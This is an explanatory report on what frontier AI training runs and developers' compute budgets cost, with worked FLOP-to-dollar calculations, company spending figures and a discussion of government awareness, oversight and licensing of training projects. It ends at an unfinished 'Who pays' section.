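# Spending on Frontier AI Training and the Case for Government Oversight

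## What is a frontier training project, and how is its cost counted?

A frontier training project is a company's whole effort to build an AI model at or near the highest capability of the time. It includes the experiments, data preparation, failed attempts, staff, and the long computation that produces the finished model. The few companies that work at this level, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend heavily. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers serving customers as well as building models.

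Developers have a commercial reason to say little about what they are building, and they usually keep the amount of computing behind a model secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that openness had a competitive downside when he disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less computing than outsiders assumed. The argument for telling governments more is that a model can become dangerous before anyone outside the company has heard of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. A rule that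 first applies when a model goes on sale comes too late for that kind of risk.

Much of the argument depends on cost, but people use "the cost of a model" to mean several very different sums. Telling them apart requires knowing what a project consists of.

### From experiments to release

A project begins with experiments. Researchers train models at various scales to find out which ideas work. They also generate synthetic data (training material written by other models) and build some models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) describe this work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Small trial models are cheap, but on some tasks they score no better than chance, so researchers can't use those tasks to tell good ideas from bad ones. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a set of tests they built to get around this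 problem.

The next step is pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each next one. With every batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) treats reinforcement learning as the second stage. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. Developers use this stage to teach a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant should.

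Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is far smaller than a frontier model, but its makers published almost everything about it, including a training timetable. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages added about two and a half days, one training on selected material such as mathematics and code and the other on long documents. The later stages, including reinforcement learning, took nine days, partly because the team ran each one several times with different settings. The total was 56 days, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this figure excludes the research that produced the training recipe.

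Testing can happen at different points in this sequence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment both during development and after deployment. A model's first use can also come before its release, since companies use new models internally before the public can try them.

Training changes a model's parameters. Inference means running the model with its parameters fixed, for example to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, and building a model can involve inference. In reinforcement learning, the model uses inference to produce many attempts at a task, which are then graded. Developers also use inference to generate synthetic training data. An observer who knew only that a data centre was running inference could not tell whether it was serving customers or helping to build the next model.

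### Converting FLOP into dollars

Developers and regulators measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition, multiplication or similar step. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

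To turn such a count into money, Denain and Wu use a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

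Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that matters because California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses it as a threshold. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, that utilisation is 40%, and that a chip rents for $2 an hour. Each chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and at $2 each these cost about $140 million. The cost rises in proportion to the FLOP:

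| Size of run | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | 32,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | $1.4 billion | 320,000 |

These inputs are illustrative, and 40% utilisation is somewhat generous. At that rate, pretraining for *Olmo 3* should have taken about 730,000 chip-hours, but the published timetable implies about 980,000, including crashes and restarts, or about 30% utilisation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42%, but for small models on no more than 160 chips. The team behind *EngGPT2* (2026) measured 21% in pretraining and only 8% in a later stage. (They priced their project using the same calculation, multiplying 250,000 chip-hours by €2 to get €500,000.) For two Chinese developers whose H800 chips have slower memory and connections than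 the H100, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning.

Low utilisation in reinforcement learning raises the cost of a run without changing its size in FLOP. If half of the 10²⁶ FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would cost about $350 million instead of $140 million. As developers shift effort towards reinforcement learning, a count of operations understates how much hardware and money they commit.

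Rents also change. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' market report *The Great GPU Shortage*. In the worked example, that increase would raise the cost from $118 million to $163 million for the same model.

Over longer periods, newer chips lower the price of computation. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as Nvidia's leading chip had in 2016, but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100. If rents followed purchase prices, the $140 million run would cost about $60 million on GB300s. These comparisons rely on the chipmakers' specifications,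 so the saving in a real run could be larger or smaller.

If an outsider knows the number of chips and the length of the run, they can multiply the two to get chip-hours without estimating FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 this way, using evidence that included satellite images of a data centre.

### Four different costs

The $140 million is a cloud-rental price, meaning what the run would cost a developer who rented every chip by the hour at market rates. Analysts like this measure because rental rates are easy to find. But it tends to overstate what large developers actually spend, since they often own their chips or have private deals with the companies that own them.

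When a developer buys its chips, amortised cost charges a training run only for the part of their value that the run uses up, because the developer still has the chips afterwards. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because better chips keep arriving. They count the value lost during the chip-hours each run used, then add the cost of electricity. Across the models they studied, rental prices were about twice as high as amortised costs. Buying the hardware outright cost far more. For GPT-4, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million, compared with $800 million to acquire the machines.

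Both measures cover only one final run. The yearly research budget covers all of a company's spending on model development, including experiments and abandoned models. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of its released models. Salaries are an additional cost. In the four projects Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up between 29% and 49% of the total development cost.

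A research budget can also grow while the final run shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An official who tracked only the size of final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

The largest sums in the news are usually capital spending, the up-front money that companies put into data centres. Across the industry it is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front, which is about 270 times the price of the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the worked example.

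The gap is so large because the run would use only a small part of the site for a short time. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300 chips, so a gigawatt would power nearly half a million. The run in the example needs 32,000 less powerful chips for three months. Epoch AI estimates that chips stay in use at the frontier for about four years after their release. The run therefore takes up less than a tenth of the site for about a sixteenth of that period, and the remaining capacity goes to experiments, other models and paying customers. The claims that a company is "spending $38 billion on AI" and that its latest model cost $140 million may both be right, even if they refer to the same site.

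A government's choice of measure depends on what it wants to find out. Capital spending shows who could train a very large model, while the cost of a training run covers only a single model. The research budget comes closest to measuring the whole effort, but companies seldom publish it. Denain and Wu could add two Chinese developers to their comparison only because both had just filed to go public.

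### Awareness, oversight and licensing

Proposals for a government role in training projects differ in how much power they would give officials. Government awareness means a government knows who is training what, at what scale and when, but this gives it no power to approve or forbid anything. Oversight adds the power to inspect a project and demand changes. Under licensing, a developer needs permission either to begin a project or to release the result.

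OpenAI's pause in August 2026 illustrates the difference between awareness, oversight, and licensing. The company itself decided to stop some of its reinforcement learning, cut risky work off from the internet, and keep its largest planned run on hold. With awareness alone, a government would have known about the planned run and its size, but OpenAI would still have made the decisions. Under oversight, inspectors could have examined the test environments and ordered the same or stricter isolation from the internet. Under licensing, OpenAI could not have resumed until an official agreed.

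Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these three powers. Cottier and colleagues observe that rising costs leave frontier development to a few rich organisations and raise concerns about "a lack of public oversight", but they do not say which powers that oversight would include. An argument for one power may not support another. A project's scale may justify requiring the company to report it, but not making the company wait for a permit. Mistakes also differ in their consequences, since a needless reporting duty creates some paperwork and some risk of leaks, whereas a needless refusal stops the work.

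A government can be aware of training projects without inspecting or licensing them, but inspection and licensing both depend on awareness. Inspectors can't visit a project they don't know exists, and a licensing office can't tell who has failed to apply unless it knows who is training large models.

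## What does one training run cost?

The largest training run on public record is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, but nobody outside xAI can confirm that number. Developers seldom publish how many chips they used or for how long, so outsiders have to estimate the cost of most frontier models from whatever information they can find.

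### Reconstructing the cost

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues developed a method for estimating training costs that shows how much guesswork is involved. From a database of 796 notable models, they picked 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, the most recent of which came out in 2023. They priced each training run in stages.

They began with the hardware. AI chips have to be installed in servers, and the servers have to be networked together. They estimated from Nvidia's prices that a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, and that the network adds another 23% to that. An A100, an Nvidia chip that sold for $15,000 in 2020, therefore costs about $30,000 once installed. Google doesn't sell its TPU chips, so the team estimated their value at about $5,000 each, which is between the likely manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

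Amortisation comes next. If training starts a year after the chip becomes available, the $30,000 has already shrunk to about $22,000. The charge is then:

cost per chip-hour = value at the start × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

The 0.32 is the team's 28% yearly loss as a continuous rate, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The A100 therefore costs about 80 cents an hour.

The team also added the cost of electricity. They multiplied the hardware's rated power by the share it draws in practice (75% for Nvidia chips), added 10–25% for cooling and power distribution, and applied the industrial electricity price. As a check, they also priced each run at cloud rates. They used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment because the quotes they had requested from cloud companies could be well below the listed prices.

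Staff costs were harder to estimate, and the team did so for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They counted the contributors named on each paper (284 for GPT-4), guessed how much of their time each had given, typically a fifth, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year. For these four models, they also multiplied the compute of the final run by about 2.2 to cover experiments and failed attempts. That raised the hardware cost of GPT-4 from $40 million to $90 million.

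With salaries added, the total passes $100 million. This may explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a higher figure for GPT-4's training cost, "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024). However, the multiplier of 2.2 is based on models from 2020 to 2022, and Epoch AI's later breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests it is too low for a company's research as a whole.

### How fast costs grew

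By this method, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double about every nine months. Using cloud prices instead gives nearly the same rate, 2.5. Excluding models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are the least certain, raises it to about 3. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the cost of any one model.

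Chips accounted for 44% of the average run's cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network for 17% and electricity for 9%. Of the full cost of developing the four models, including staff, computing hardware made up 47–64% and electricity only 2–6%. The most expensive run in the study was GPT-4's, followed by Gemini Ultra's at $30 million.

Those figures are now out of date. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's model database up to July 2026. By then the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is about a doubling each year, slower than the earlier trend.

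Other measures show faster growth. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year, which is about what fivefold yearly growth in training compute would produce, given how fast the price of chip performance has fallen. But if costs had risen 3.5 times a year since GPT-4, the most expensive training run would now cost more than $2.5 billion, and no public estimate is close to that.

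Either the growth of single runs has slowed or the most expensive ones are missing from the database, which has cost estimates for only some models. Figures for one company, Anthropic, provide a check. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. At rental prices, that is less than about $100–140 million per model.

### The billion-dollar forecasts

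Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, up from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023. The forecast covers amortised hardware and energy for the final run. Even if the GPT-4 figure they started from is exactly right, their interval for the growth rate gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

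With a month to go, the public record is about half the central forecast. Grok 4 was ahead of the trend when xAI released it in July 2025, because the forecast implied a cost of about $310 million by then. A year later, the trend had reached about $740 million, but the record had hardly changed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected much faster growth. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", according to Fortune. In April 2024 he said that current models cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, The Decoder reported. Later that year he told a podcast that he expected costs of $10 billion or even $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to Entrepreneur.

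If Amodei meant the cost of a single run, the 2025 forecast was far too high. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, a twentieth of the $10 billion forecast. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025).

He does not define "cost" in any of these remarks. Cottier and colleagues took his $1 billion for 2024 to be an amortised figure, but he may have meant the price of the machines, which for GPT-4 was twenty times the amortised cost. In that case his forecast would look less extravagant, because Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data centre built by Amazon for Anthropic at $35 billion.

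A change of direction at OpenAI also helps explain the gap. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, each new GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, which would cost about $1.4 billion at the prices in the earlier worked example. But OpenAI scaled back for GPT-5 after GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

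### DeepSeek's low figures

The Chinese company DeepSeek published costs that seemed far below the industry's norm. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for V3, a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives $294,000 for R1, which the company built on V3's base model and trained to reason through problems step by step. Both figures are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

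| Work | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figure is credible for what it covers. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses separate formulas to estimate 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

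DeepSeek's V3 run cost little because it was small. Grok 4 took roughly 150 times as many operations. DeepSeek paid more per operation, about $1.7 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about $1 million for Grok 4. V3 was remarkable for being so capable with so little computation.

DeepSeek's V3 report says that its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours of later training are far too few to include training that model. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on other chips, as well as the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* prices at about $6 million. Estimates for the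 whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

Many readers nevertheless took these figures as the price of building a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek's cheap models had already prompted investors to sell technology shares in January 2025. When the R1 figure came out that September, CTV News compared it with the much higher figures reported for American rivals. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* said that Amodei's forecasts "appear to have been completely shot down". But the $294,000 covered only the last stages of training, while Amodei was forecasting the cost of complete future frontier models. "Training cost" can mean either, and headlines can easily leave out the exclusions stated in a technical paper.

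Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison for V3, because DeepSeek described the two as similar in ability. Amodei said Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", as quoted in Epoch AI's list of large models. On that basis, V3's run cost perhaps a tenth to a quarter as much. Altman's $100 million figure for GPT-4 is 340 times R1's $294,000, but the two figures cover different work.

### How wrong an outside estimate can be

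Cottier and colleagues tested their methods on OPT-175B, whose developers at Meta had published a logbook. It records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price method gave $1.5 million, which is 25% too low, and the amortised method gave $700,000. The amortised estimate is further off partly because it isn't meant to measure the cost of renting hardware.

The errors are larger for models whose developers publish less. The team thinks the true amortised cost of a model trained on Nvidia chips could be between 0.3 and 4 times its central estimate, which gives a range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The range for Gemini Ultra, which was trained on chips that Google does not sell, is proportionally wider, from $6 million to $150 million.

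Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways, once from rental rates and once from depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement doesn't show that the figure is right, because both calculations start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred that number from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If the true number of chip-hours were half as large, both results would be double the true cost and would still agree.

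Informed outsiders can also revise their estimates quickly. After Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, lowered an earlier guess about the hardware behind some of the company's Opus models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

The cost of training GPT-4.5 is uncertain mainly because OpenAI has not published how many chips it used or how long the run lasted. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion, roughly nine times as much. Both extremes are unlikely, since all three values would have to fall at the same end of their ranges. If OpenAI had published the number of chips and the length of the run, only the hourly price would be uncertain, and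 the high estimate would be twice the low one instead of nine times.

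## How much do developers spend in all, and on what?

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about seventy training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $140 million each, the price in the earlier worked example. The figure is public because American companies have to publish their accounts before selling shares on the stock market, which Anthropic decided to do. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, on October 26 and added its third-quarter results a week later.

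### Anthropic's compute bill

The first filing covered the six months to June 2026, when compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The research firm Sacra gives the third-quarter figure and a nine-month total of $18.808 billion, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025.

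| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

Compute is by far Anthropic's largest expense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion, so compute and infrastructure made up 56% of the total.

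Spending has grown faster than the computing it buys. Anthropic spent about $5 billion of the third-quarter total on compute rented at short notice. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the interim accounts are unaudited.

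Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold each year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and its third-quarter bill in 2026 was equivalent to about $39 billion a year, or 91 times as much. The midpoints of those two periods are a little over three years apart, so its spending grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, close to the estimate. Recent growth has been slightly faster, with the third-quarter bill 4.8 times that of a year earlier, although the high price of short-term compute explains part of the rise.

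Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and court testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That would be a 3.1-fold increase. OpenAI's own disclosures show that its electrical capacity grew at a similar pace, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, its computing power grew faster, by about four times a year.

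If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. That would be 57% of OpenAI's planned spending, up from just over 40% in 2025.

### Research and serving customers

Developers pay for compute both to develop models and to run them for customers. Anthropic estimated in its filing that most of its first-half compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That means it spent at least $4.5 billion on research and development in those six months and less than $3 billion on serving customers.

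Epoch AI had earlier put together a breakdown for 2025 from reports in The Information, a technology news site. The breakdown also covers two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
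| Compute for serving customers | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and other costs | $2,900 million | $134 million | $120 million |
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |

On these figures, serving customers took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though sales were growing very quickly. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving in 2025 and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026.

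The 2025 figures are less reliable than those in the filing. They draw on projections from December 2025 that The Information had seen, and Epoch AI estimated the serving cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the rest of the revenue went on inference. Still, the total fits the later accounts. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and $4.381 billion of that in the first nine months, it spent about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is between the amounts for the quarters before and after.

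The split between research and serving customers differs from company to company, partly because some have far more customers. Research accounted for 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's. At OpenAI, which has around a billion users, research and serving each used roughly half of the compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research's share was larger the year before.

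A government that saw only a company's total compute bill could therefore badly misjudge how much development the company was doing. Research accounts for half of OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill, or about $8 billion. If a company that divided its spending as Z.ai does had the same bill, research would account for about $15 billion.

### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final runs, the training runs that produce released models. The total came from press reports. For the final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of renting the chips for each model that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. This window starts and ends three months later than the spending year because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. The estimate leaves out "derisking runs", the trial runs that developers use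 to prepare for the final one.

Denain and Wu then repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Developer | Research compute over one year | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because the calculation removes the cost of training those models but not the cost of the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers computing services bought from other companies but not the chips it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

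Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively less on experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's figure supports this, but Z.ai's doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but all three spent most of their research money on something other than final training runs.

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of that remainder into experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. One use that seems to be growing is running finished models as research assistants, which is technically inference but serves research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

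The shares also measure money, not FLOP. Researchers leave chips idle between experiments, restart failed jobs and spend time finding bugs, whereas a team running a final training job tries to keep every chip busy. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run, so final runs make up a larger share of a company's FLOP than of its spending.

### How a $140 million run fits into a $10 billion quarter

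These divisions help reconcile Anthropic's budget with its training costs. A 10²⁶ FLOP run at $140 million would have taken 1.4% of the third-quarter compute bill, or about 31 hours of spending at the average rate. With the wider range of rents and utilisation that Denain and Wu use for pretraining, the same run would cost $120 million to $560 million, or 1.2% to 5.7% of the bill.

To see where the remaining money might go, suppose that serving customers took a third of the third-quarter bill, about the most it could have taken in the first half. Suppose also that Anthropic divides its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024. The bill would then break down as follows:

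| Use | Amount | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $3.3 billion | 33% |
| Final training runs | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $5.9 billion | 60% |

The $0.6 billion would pay for four or five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter. This figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic hasn't published how it divides compute between experiments and final runs, and OpenAI's split may have changed since 2024. But even if Anthropic put a quarter of its research compute into final runs, they would account for only a sixth of the bill.

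The largest item in this breakdown, at $5.9 billion, is also the hardest for a regulator to see. A rule that applies to individual runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss nearly all of it, because a developer can spend that sum on thousands of experiments that each fall far below the threshold.

### Google, Meta, SpaceX and the smaller developers

Google, Meta and SpaceX don't publish what they spend on compute for frontier AI. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies, and xAI became part of SpaceX. The parent companies publish their capital spending, but it covers far more than frontier model development. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' total expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of which secures data-centre leases and power contracts for later years.

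Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Google's models to companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on its apps. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest this work and frontier AI each used about half of Meta's chips, although Meta has since moved more of its effort to frontier AI.

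Epoch AI therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
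| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates give a rough idea of spending. OpenAI's reported $16 billion for 2025 comes to about $9,200 for each H100-equivalent it had at the end of the year. Anthropic's $6.8 billion comes to about $5,700, perhaps because much of its capacity arrived late in the year. At those two rates, Google DeepMind's compute for 2025 would have cost $9–15 billion, Meta's $6–9 billion and SpaceX's $3.5–5.6 billion. The true sums could easily lie outside these ranges, because the chip counts are uncertain and Google and Meta, which own most of their chips, probably pay less than a company that rents.

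SpaceX's position changed in 2026, when it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The data centre has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. A data centre's owner can therefore compete directly with the company training models in it, and anyone relying on ownership records alone would identify the wrong developer.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $107 million a day, so MiniMax's spending on research compute for a year would have covered less than a day and a half of Anthropic's spending.

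### Commitments for future compute

Developers also sign contracts for capacity they will use years later. Anthropic left the total for these contracts blank in its October filing, so journalists and analysts added them up and got very different totals. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted seven contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a round figure for all the company's compute commitments. Anthropic gave its own total in November.

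| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| About $800 billion | Downing, Mowshowitz | Contracts for AI chips (Downing); compute commitments in general (Mowshowitz) |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's November filing, as reported by Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |

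Part of the gap may come from contracts that Forlini lists separately. They include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's chips through 2029 and $125.2 billion in lease payments for Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to lease equipment for its own dedicated data centres. Adding both to Forlini's total gives about $800 billion, although that total may already include them.

The $895.4 billion figure is the best of these because it is the company's own and the most recent. It covers more than compute, but compute and infrastructure account for "substantially all" of it. It went out of date as Anthropic signed more contracts. The commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

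At the third-quarter rate, $895.4 billion would pay for nearly 23 years of compute. The comparison exaggerates the burden in one way, since some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years. But the payments are unlikely to be spread evenly. The Anthropic Direct leases last five years and average $25 billion a year, and the SpaceX deals end in 2029. Together, those two arrangements could cost more per year than Anthropic now spends on all its compute.

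Anthropic may not have to pay all of this money, either. Tully calculated that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it even if it doesn't use the capacity. The SpaceX total is a maximum. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records a cancellable agreement at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

When Anthropic announced its Series H fundraising, it listed agreements with Amazon for computing capacity that would draw up to five gigawatts of electricity, and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. By comparison, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for all its operations at the end of 2025.

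Commitments show how much computing a company expects to have and roughly when, but not how the company will use it. The same contract can pay for experiments, a very large training run or answering customers' queries.

### Who pays

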